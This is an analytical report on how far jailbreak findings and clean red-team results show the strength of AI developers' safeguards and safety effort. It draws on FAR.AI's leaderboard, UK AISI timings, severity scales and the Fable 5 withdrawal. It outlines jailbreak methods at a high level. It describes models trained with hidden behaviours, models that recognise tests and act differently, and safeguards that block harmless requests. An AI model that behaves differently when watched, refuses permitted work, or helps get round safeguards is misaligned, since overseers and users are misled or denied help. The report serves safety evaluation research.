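People readily treat repeated evidence as if it were new. Schum and Martin asked 20 people to weigh evidence in court cases, including four instances in which a second witness repeated what the first had said. Participants gave the second witness about as much weight as the first when they judged each item as a whole. The second witness typically got between a sixth and two-thirds as much weight as the first when participants estimated the separate probabilities and the researchers combined them. An auditor could similarly estimate how probable the second jailbreak was once testers had found the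 first.

Clustering inflates clean results too. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 153 independent prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result would then roughly halve the odds instead of cutting them fourteenfold. The correction is only approximate, but even a modest correlation clearly matters.

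Developers' reports often leave out what an auditor would need to make this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Users would care about the share of responses that were harmful, because they receive individual responses.

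### Hard findings and clean results

Now suppose an expert searches for 40 hours. With weak safeguards, the expert finds a flaw 99% of the time, and with strong ones 90% of the time. If the first hour of this search has the same chances of success as before, the possible results compare as follows, again with illustrative figures:

| Result | Probability if safeguards are weak | Probability if safeguards are strong | Ratio for weak safeguards | Ratio for weak process |
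|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the first hour | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 2.9 |
| Flaw at some point in the 40 hours | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Flaw, but only after the first hour | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| No flaw in 40 hours | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

An auditor who knows only that 40 hours of expert work produced a jailbreak can infer almost nothing about the safeguards and even less about the developer's safety process. Headlines about experts breaking a model often provide similarly weak evidence.

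If the auditor also learns that the first hour produced nothing, the jailbreak becomes evidence that the safeguards are strong, because weak safeguards would probably have failed in that hour. A report that gives the time of discovery can therefore support the opposite conclusion from one that gives only the result.

In this example, a clean result after 40 hours cuts the odds of weak safeguards by a factor of ten, so clean results can be informative. The odds of a weak process fall less, by a factor of about 2.2. Clean results are also rare. If the process is equally likely to be weak or strong, only about six searches in a hundred would end without finding a flaw.

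McGraw's term "badness-ometer" describes tests that careless developers can prepare for. Weak safeguards pass these tests almost as often as strong ones, so the likelihood ratio for a clean result is close to 1, and a pass is little evidence that the safeguards are strong.

### Where the probabilities could come from

The result depends on the assumed rates. If weak processes produced weak safeguards 50% of the time and strong ones did so 40% of the time, an easy finding would be only 1.2 times as likely under a weak process as under a strong one. Choosing between these figures and the earlier ones requires evidence of how developers actually differ.

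The probabilities for the safeguards are easier to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute proposes that developers red-team their safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. To turn these estimates into a likelihood ratio, testers also need a positive control, a model they already know has the weakness. If they break the control in nine campaigns out of ten, q₁ is about 0.9. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests catch them, and argues that nobody can weigh a clean result without that rate.

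In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used positive controls to test an AI investigator. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had the investigator try to identify them. It succeeded in 35.5% of its runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best additional tool. At the lower rate, a clean result would cut the odds that a model has a hidden behaviour by only about a third, even if the investigator never raised a false alarm.

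Success depended heavily on how the researchers made the controls. With the best tool, the investigator identified over 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents describing them. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. Jailbreak controls could have a similar problem. A model with its filter switched off may be far easier to break than one with a badly built filter, so a q₁ measured with the filter off would be too high.

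Sheshadri and colleagues also had the investigator end every run with ten guesses, so their test estimates q₁ but not q₀. Kaur expects q₀ to be harder to estimate in general, because doing so requires a model that really is acceptable. An auditor who can't measure q₀ can use an upper bound for it, which understates the strength of the evidence.

Experts could estimate the missing probabilities by judgement, but some decline to. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They asked how much more likely each test result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false, but did not report numerical ratios because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence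 too dependent on one another. A precise ratio would also not settle the main disagreement, which was over whether the tests measured the right thing.

They instead used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in actual use. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine that evidence, though the results were not directly useful.

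This is a fair objection to quoting 2.9 as a measured ratio, but a weaker one to the calculation itself. The calculation shows that the ratio for the process must be smaller than the ratio for the safeguards unless the finding carries separate information about the process. Barrett and colleagues also argue that product tests alone can't justify releasing a system that could cause severe harm, and that reviewers need evidence about the developer's process and organisation too. Safety regulators in aviation and nuclear power already require both kinds of evidence.

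### Models that recognise tests

A positive control can also mislead if the real model behaves differently when tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures whether models can tell tests from real use, notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Suppose testers break a control model 90% of the time, but break a real model with equally weak safeguards only 50% of the time because it recognises the test and refuses more often. With q₀ still at 0.05, the auditor will think a clean result has cut the odds of weak safeguards by a factor of 9.5, when it has cut them by a factor of only 1.9. A finding would still be good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10 instead of 18. Such test recognition therefore weakens clean results as evidence much more than it weakens findings. If a model instead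 complies more readily because it treats the request as a harmless exercise, findings become less reliable.

Models can evidently detect many tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed enough between test prompts and ordinary ones for a simple classifier to tell the two apart better than chance. Models don't necessarily act on this difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

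## Whether easy findings track developers' safety effort

The likelihood ratio of 2.9 for an easy finding depended on invented figures for how often good and bad processes lead to weak safeguards. Two organisations have compared how hard real models are to jailbreak. Their results give only indirect evidence of whether easy findings go with low effort, because neither organisation measured the developers' effort.

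### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, by finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability. The later system took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

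Luck could occasionally produce a gap this large. If the two systems were equally secure and a tester had the same small chance of success in every minute, one search would last at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. The institute presumably chose this pair because the gap was striking, which makes luck a somewhat better explanation than it would be for a pair picked at random. But luck doesn't explain why a publicly known flaw still worked on one system while the other required a new attack.

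The institute sees similar differences among models released at about the same time. Some can be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone can look up, while others take specialists many hours to break. The institute thinks this usually depends on how much effort and money a company has put into building, testing and deploying defences, and on which of its systems it chooses to defend best.

This is the critics' most direct support, and it comes from people who have tested the leading companies' safeguards in partnership with them. But the institute gives no figures for the companies' staff, budgets or hours. It also doesn't name the systems, so outsiders can't compare the results with what is known about each developer. Its two explanations also have different implications. A company that has excellent safeguards but leaves them off a model it considers harmless has made a decision about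 risk, which may be a good one.

### Capability does not explain the difference

Some models might resist jailbreaks better simply because they are more intelligent, in which case their developers would deserve less credit. The institute checked this by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of ability, with how often attacks from a public red-teaming competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.3), so a straight line through the data accounts for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

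More ability can even make a model easier to attack. It may understand a disguised request that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

Other data support the same conclusion. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* reports that models with better reasoning are not necessarily more secure. In the August 2026 rankings in F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open Closed Gap Security Is Not*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest capability score and a security score of 98.01. Grok 4.5 had the lowest security score, 45.20, although it was the most capable model its developer had ever had in the rankings.

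These results rule out one explanation other than safety effort, but several others remain. Developers also differ in how much money they have, when they started working on safeguards, and how many harmless requests they are willing to refuse.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The UK institute's comparison doesn't name the systems and includes only a few published times. FAR.AI named the models in its June and July 2026 test and attacked all of them in the same way (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

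FAR.AI assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. It adapted them instead of copying them, because developers tend to patch the exact wording of well-known attacks. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The targets were 360 harmful requests, split evenly among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and the other half stated a harmful aim openly. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then on 24 more, and dropped it from a domain if it worked on fewer than half. It ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted each as a universal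 jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The red-teamer did not tailor the combinations to any model, yet 77% of them were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain for Grok 4.5, and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither luck nor unusually thorough testing can explain rates that high. Someone with this red-teamer's knowledge would probably break Grok on the first or second try.

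FAR.AI also tested earlier models from some of the same companies. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, but many in Grok 4.3. This is some evidence that developers differ persistently from one release to the next, as the covariance formula for producers requires. But it covers only two releases per company, and successive models from one company may share most of their safeguards.

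### What the prices mean

FAR.AI got the $58 by dividing what it spent on Grok by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes this as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI's own results show this is wrong, since neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain.

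Timm and colleagues also calculate a more careful price, which includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable and allows for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. By this measure, excluding biology, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. The models stay in the same order, but cyber, which was Grok's cheapest domain at $24 by the simple average, becomes the most expensive of the four at $206. A regulator could therefore put some trust in the order of the models, but much less in which of Grok's domains is the weakest.

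The $14,000 is a lower bound rather than a measured cost. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would, and finding one that rare would cost roughly $14,000. A longer test with no successes would have produced a higher figure for the same model. The gap between the best and worst models is therefore at least 240-fold, but only for attackers who combine these techniques at random.

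Other attackers may find jailbreaks for less money. The UK institute's red team took a few hours to find one that got Fable 5 to answer single hacking questions. Even at $150 an hour, that would have cost far less than $14,000, although the jailbreak may not have met FAR.AI's 75% standard.

### Mistakes by the judge

An answer counted as a success only if three automated evaluators agreed. FAR.AI's red team checked the evaluators against 600 answers that people had labelled. The evaluators wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, which is too few to create a false universal jailbreak. But they missed 23.6% of successful attacks, so the true number of jailbreaks was probably higher than FAR.AI reported.

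In biology, the evaluators missed a third of the successes. If that rate applied evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would appear to work on only 67% of them and fall short of the 75% bar. Timm and colleagues argue that missed successes do not affect the comparison between models. But the misses could affect the comparison between domains, because the evaluators missed only 11% in cyber.

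The errors are probably uneven, which makes this problem less serious. In explosives, the evaluators missed 27% of successes. By the same arithmetic, that is enough to hide a perfect jailbreak, but FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks there for both of the weaker models. It also found ten in biology for Grok 4.3, so jailbreaks could meet the threshold despite the errors.

The evidence for the two strong developers also has a gap. The final labels counted none of the 100 labelled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or the 100 from GPT-5.5 as a real jailbreak, so FAR.AI could not measure how often its evaluators would miss one on these companies' models. The evaluators might have missed a few jailbreaks, but it would be surprising if they had missed hundreds.

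### Whether easy attacks reveal wider weakness

FAR.AI's data seem to show whether a model with one easy jailbreak has other weaknesses. The data include ten pairs of success rates, covering Grok and Gemini in five domains each. One rate in each pair comes from the random search and the other from the expert's. Ranking the ten from weakest to strongest gives nearly the same order with either rate, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Timm and colleagues conclude that expert guidance improves attacks on weak points that random search has already exposed.

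If that holds generally, a quick test could replace a more laborious one, and an easy finding would be a good sign of wider weakness. However, the correlation is less impressive than it looks, because both searches drew on the same 67 techniques, so some agreement was inevitable. The ten pairs also come from only two models. Grok was generally weaker than Gemini, and both models defended biology better than the other domains. Those two differences could largely account for the high correlation.

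A stricter check would use a different kind of attack. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks on 15 closed models with attacks spread over a conversation. For eight of the models, the two success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. The success rate was more than 54 points higher in conversation for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but lower for three Amazon models. For GPT-5.4, it was 2.7% with single messages and 24.7% in conversation.

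So a model may be easy to jailbreak with one kind of attack and fairly resistant to another. An easy jailbreak is decent evidence that similar methods will work but rather poor evidence about different ones. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems, but that wouldn't explain why the results moved in both directions.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. These can be very effective against strong safeguards, but running them for every technique and request would have cost too much. In an interview covered in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

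An easy test is a sensible way to judge effort because the hardest attacks break nearly everything and so would not distinguish between developers. However, an easy test lets FAR.AI identify poor safeguards but not rank good ones. FAR.AI's results give no reason to think that Fable 5 is better defended than GPT-5.6 Sol, or the reverse.

### Repairs in one domain

The expert search found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, it found about as many or more for Grok 4.5, and the random search found more overall. A general improvement in the model would probably have shown up in more than one domain, so the most likely explanation is that SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, worked on biology in particular.

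FAR.AI also recorded how often each company's systems blocked a plain harmful request before the model began to answer. The table below averages the rates for the two sets of requests and marks as "broken" each case in which the random search found a universal jailbreak:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
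| Chemical | 39%, broken | 1%, broken | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%, broken | 0%, broken | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0%, broken | 0%, broken | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0%, broken | 0%, broken | 88% | 100% |

In nine of the 20 cases, the system blocked more than 80% of plain requests, and random search broke none of these nine. It broke eight of the other eleven. The three it did not break all involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which must have had other effective protections, such as refusal training or filters on its answers.

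All four companies evidently know how to build a filter that blocks most biology requests, but three of them had not done the same for explosives, or had tried it and decided against it. Comparing domains within a company gives better evidence for the institute's view than comparing companies, because almost everything else stays the same. For example, the same staff built Grok's protections for biology and for explosives, with the same money and the same underlying model.

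For the same reason, Grok's explosives jailbreaks fit better with deliberate priorities than with general incompetence. The company may have started with the danger it considered worst and either not reached the others or not intended to. Whether that reflects badly on the company depends on how it weighed the risks, which outsiders can't tell from the jailbreaks.

FAR.AI measured blocking on requests without any jailbreak, and it published no such rates for Grok 4.3, so it is a guess that SpaceXAI added or strengthened its biology filter between the two versions. FAR.AI also sent only harmful requests, so its results can't show whether a system that blocks every harmful request about chemistry also blocks legitimate questions from chemistry students.

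### Whether failure shows neglect

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it suggests governments could require when they buy AI systems. A model meets the standard if no readily discoverable jailbreak of the kinds tested can reliably get it to help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. FAR.AI doesn't regard passing as proof of security, but it says a model that fails lacks publicly described defences that several other developers already use.

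If this is right, a developer can't excuse an easy jailbreak by saying that nobody knows how to prevent it. Two companies prevented the attacks in FAR.AI's test, in products on sale in the same month. Many of the techniques had been public for some time. In the earlier illustrative figures, that doubled the likelihood ratio for a weak process, from 2.9 to 5.8.

The evidence still doesn't establish neglect, because a published defence can take a long time to copy. Timm and colleagues think the best safeguards they tested came from more than a year of repeated work, and they point out that Anthropic deployed its layered filters in May 2025 and OpenAI did so in July 2025. A company that began a year later could be working just as hard and still fail. Its failure would show that it started late, not that it neglected safety, though starting late is a fair criticism of a company selling a model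 this capable.

The launch statement goes further and calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". This may well be true of the companies FAR.AI tested. But if weak safeguards are a choice, an easy jailbreak is evidence about a company's priorities more than its competence. A regulator could help an incompetent developer or supervise it more closely, but it would have to give a developer that has decided stronger filters aren't worth the lost customers a reason to change that decision.

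Passing the test is even weaker evidence about upstream safety work. Developer B, which bought a filter three weeks before launch, might pass if the filter is good. FAR.AI also gave the companies an unredacted copy of its findings before publication so they could fix the problems. That was right for safety, but a company's next score will partly reflect how well it responded to this test. FAR.AI plans to revise the attacks over time, which should reduce this effect.

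### Later models and other rankings

Tests from late 2026 show roughly the same order with smaller gaps, at least among the companies they cover. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with a chemical or biological weapon:

| Model, released November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
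| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model was jailbroken two to four times as often as OpenAI's best model. In July, FAR.AI had found 18 universal jailbreaks in Google's model by random search and none in OpenAI's. These are different measurements, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that Google has caught up. All three models also did slightly worse in biology than in chemistry, contrary to what FAR.AI's results would suggest. FAR.AI and Gray Swan used different requests, and Gray Swan's biology questions may be harder to recognise as dangerous.

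Rankings by other companies disagree much more. In 0din's *LLM Rankings*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the most exposed model: 36% of 1,385 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 34% for Grok 4.20. But in Cisco's study, GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest success rates for single-message attacks, so a buyer could justify either choosing or rejecting it, depending on the ranking.

Two testers can also differ about whether one developer is improving. F5 Labs gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 70.28 and Grok 4.5 only 45.20, which suggests that SpaceXAI's safeguards got much worse. FAR.AI found the newer model stronger in biology but no better in the other domains. A difference between developers is worth taking seriously when it is large and appears across several methods. Grok's poor position comes closer to meeting those conditions than most of the other differences do.

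Some of the disagreement may come from the products themselves. Cisco found that conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 45 percentage points less often with its reasoning mode on. Users may not know which setting they are getting. The biosecurity group SecureBio regularly sends the same 542 biology prompts to models already on the market. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' scores stayed flat in results from October and early November 2026, but that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%.

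That result also suggests that strong safeguards can block harmless requests, since the model was failing to answer well over half of the harmless questions before the change. A ranking based only on jailbreaks would put a model that refused everything at the top. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a new index meant to avoid this problem by scoring models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones of the same type. It gives more weight to refusals because it covers only harms that almost everybody condemns. An index like this is a fairer basis for comparing developers' work on safeguards, because blocking attacks is much easier for a developer that is willing to block harmless requests too.

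Even a developer at the top of these tables can have an easily found weakness late in development. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early copy of the model with its biology filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them under the same conditions. SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every such request.

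The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably never have been exposed. Still, within four days outsiders had found that one layer of protection was much weaker than in an earlier model. OpenAI does well on almost every measure here, so treating easy late findings as a reliable sign of low effort would have led to the wrong conclusion about it.

### Open models

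FAR.AI tested only models that run on their developers' own computers. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to safeguard because users can switch off any external filter and easily remove the model's trained refusals. Davies estimates that open models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Even so, the UK AI Security Institute found that breaking an open model took about as long as breaking a closed one from a poorly defended provider. The same ten-minute jailbreak would therefore imply different things about the two developers. The closed provider could have added filters but did not, while the open developer may have done everything currently possible. A critic of the open developer would really be objecting to its decision to publish the parameters.

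Comparisons need to specify whether they measure a model's danger or its developer's safety effort. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models without safety filters, because that is how a motivated attacker would use them. The scores give a realistic picture of the danger but are a poor guide to how hard an open model's developer worked on safety. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst in Gray Swan's tests of how models behave as autonomous agents. The same caution applies to that result, which in any case is a separate matter from jailbreaks.

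### Ratings of companies' safety practices

Another test of the effort explanation is whether companies with easily broken models also score poorly on direct ratings of their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes such ratings in its AI Safety Index. Agreement between these ratings and the jailbreak results would be encouraging, but it might prove very little.

The main problem is that the comparison covers only four companies. In FAR.AI's results, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first, Google came third and SpaceXAI came last. Two of the 24 possible rankings of four companies fit this pattern, so a rating unrelated to safety would match it one time in twelve. Adding more models from the same companies would not help much, because a company's practices change slowly and its models share safeguards.

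The two kinds of rating may also agree for reasons that have nothing to do with effort on safeguards. A rich company can afford both good filters and staff to write the long safety documents that outside graders read. If the graders count jailbreak tests among their evidence, some of the agreement comes from using the same evidence in both ratings. Disagreement would be just as hard to interpret, since a company might publish little and protect its models well.

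The comparison between domains within one company avoids most of these problems, and investigators could take it much further. They would need to know how many people worked on each domain's safeguards, for how long, and how many harmless requests the company was prepared to block. They could then check whether outside testers took longer to break the safeguards that got more work. Testers such as the UK institute already record their hours, but the developers would have to supply the other information.

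## Severity, and findings that may not be defects

Comparisons between developers work only if testers agree on what counts as a jailbreak. They mostly agree that a model explaining how to make a nerve agent counts. They agree much less about cybersecurity, where the same answer can help one person attack a system and another repair it. A defect is a departure from a requirement, so a finding means little until somebody has stated what the model must refuse.

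0DIN, a bounty programme for jailbreaks, at first scored them on four subjects: making crystal meth, making nerve agents, reproducing the text of Harry Potter, and censorship about Tiananmen Square. If a developer has trained its model not to discuss the 1989 massacre, a user who gets an accurate account of it has jailbroken the model, but most people would say that the model's refusal to discuss the massacre was the defect.

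In ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management, a nonconformity is any failure to meet a requirement, and a defect is a nonconformity that affects the product's intended use. A jailbreak is always a nonconformity, because the model gives help that its developer meant it to refuse. Whether it is also a defect depends on what help the model gave.

### Critical, major and minor defects

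Inspectors have long sorted defects by severity. MIL-STD-105, the US military's old standard for acceptance sampling, used three classes. A critical defect is likely to make the product dangerous to the people who use or maintain it, a major one is likely to make it fail or become much less useful, and a minor one has little effect on its use. On a kettle, these might be a live wire touching the handle, a heating element that burns out in a week, and a scratch.

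Each class has its own acceptance number. Under a common plan for consumer goods, an inspector takes 125 pieces from a lot of 2,000 and accepts the lot if they have no more than seven major defects and ten minor ones. A single critical defect is enough to reject it. Buyer and supplier normally agree on how to classify defects before the first delivery, so they don't have to argue about scratches when the goods arrive.

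Anthropic also sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filter blocks only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of such behaviours. These categories confuse harm with breadth. Anthropic expects narrow jailbreaks to be of low to moderate severity, but complete instructions for one terrible weapon would be narrow, and an inspector would call that a critical defect.

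### Severity scores for software

Security specialists usually rate the severity of a software flaw with a number instead of a class. They most often use the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), or CVSS, from FIRST, an association of security teams. Base metrics cover what stays the same everywhere, such as whether an attacker needs physical access to the machine. Threat metrics cover what changes over time, such as whether attack code is circulating, and environmental metrics cover the particular user's situation. Together they produce a score from 0 to 10. If nobody fills in the threat and environmental metrics, the calculation assumes the worst, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023).

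Most published scores are therefore worst cases, and people have relied on them too much. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the Resilient Cyber newsletter, reports that US federal agencies for years set repair deadlines mainly by base score. Research found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The government has since switched to a method that considers, among other things, whether attackers are actually using a flaw. According to the article, jailbreak scores are likely to have the same problem, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers.

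CVSS was also designed to rate flaws, not the programmers who made them. A small slip can cause a severe flaw, as with Heartbleed, where one missing length check exposed private data on hundreds of thousands of web servers in 2014. A careless team can also produce dozens of flaws that are all minor.

### What a jailbreak score should measure

A useful score for jailbreaks would cover at least five dimensions:

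- breadth, or how many kinds of harmful task the jailbreak unlocks
- how much harm the output could do
- how much it adds to what an attacker could get from other tools
- how much skill somebody needs to use it
- how reliably it works when repeated

An auditor judging the developer should weight these very differently from an official deciding how urgently to respond. The official needs to know the jailbreak's advantage over other tools, but that advantage depends on what everybody else has released. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner already detects the flaw, even though the safeguards would have failed in the same way.

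In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. A database attack that appears in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the last, so adding the scores for the four criteria is like adding logarithms, which multiplies the underlying quantities. That is reasonable for harm, because a jailbreak that works on ten times as many tasks and reaches ten times as many attackers could do about a hundred times the damage. But adding a zero leaves the other scores intact, even when a zero on one criterion should mean there is no harm. Anthropic therefore needs a special rule that a jailbreak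 that gives attackers no new capability gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic can also raise the final level above the one the total gives, for instance if it has no quick repair, but can't lower it.

The scale has a weakness for anybody judging a developer. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work, but also if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Secrecy reduces the danger, but a jailbreak that somebody found in ten minutes and reported privately would get the same score as one that took months, even though it reflects much worse on the safeguards.

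0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a different scale, from 0 to 10. A jailbreak scores higher if it works on more companies' models and if an attacker can easily redirect it to new subjects. The scoring makes sense for a bounty programme, because a method that breaks ten models is more dangerous than one that breaks a single model. But raising the score for each additional model is misleading when judging one developer, because a weakness that ten developers share is poor evidence about any of them.

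In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the rating's criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to Anthropic's. OWASP, a software security non-profit, is developing a broader system that covers all kinds of AI vulnerabilities.

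None of these scales will help much if developers apply them in private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that developers themselves grade the reports they receive, often by criteria they don't publish. One company might put a flaw in its top severity class while another treats it as minor, and every company has a reason to understate severity. There is also no agreed definition of "universal". FAR.AI chose its own threshold of 75% of requests, and Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic and its partners are still working on a standard definition.

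The number of findings depends on the definition used. An earlier Anthropic bounty asked researchers for universal jailbreaks, so a hundred narrow ones would not have met its goal.

### From launch to withdrawal and back

The Fable 5 episode of June 2026 shows the consequences of not agreeing on the classes beforehand. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was released to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used.

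Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors. According to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that other companies' leading models were also a concern.

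On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the demand came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline. The export directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with the retrained filter. The system passes any request that filter blocks to the older Opus 4.8.

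The best outside description of the finding comes from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. Anthropic privately shared the research paper with her and asked for her opinion. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes how the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

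On the five dimensions, the finding looks like this:

| Dimension | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Finding and repairing flaws in code that the user supplies |
| Possible harm | Apparently small, since the flaws were already known or planted |
| Advantage over other tools | None in Anthropic's tests, where three other models found the same flaws |
| Skill required | Little for the request, more for the manual steps |
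| Repeatability | No published figure |

In one case the output included code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's paper could check it. On Anthropic's own scale, a jailbreak with no capability gain would get CJS-0.

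Anthropic drafted that scale after the dispute, which is a reason for some suspicion. But Amazon, which had reported the jailbreak, helped draft it.

### Whether the finding was a defect

The government treated a known bypass as reason enough to demand the model's withdrawal. It didn't explain why in its directive, but there is a decent case for it. Anthropic had repeatedly described models of the Mythos class as too dangerous for the general public. Fable 5 was the same model behind a barrier, and that barrier was the whole justification for releasing it. Within days somebody had bypassed it, and officials could not yet know how much further the same method would go. Nolan reports that Bessent was already leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because of what attacks using it could do to the financial system. A short withdrawal would do little harm compared with such an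 attack.

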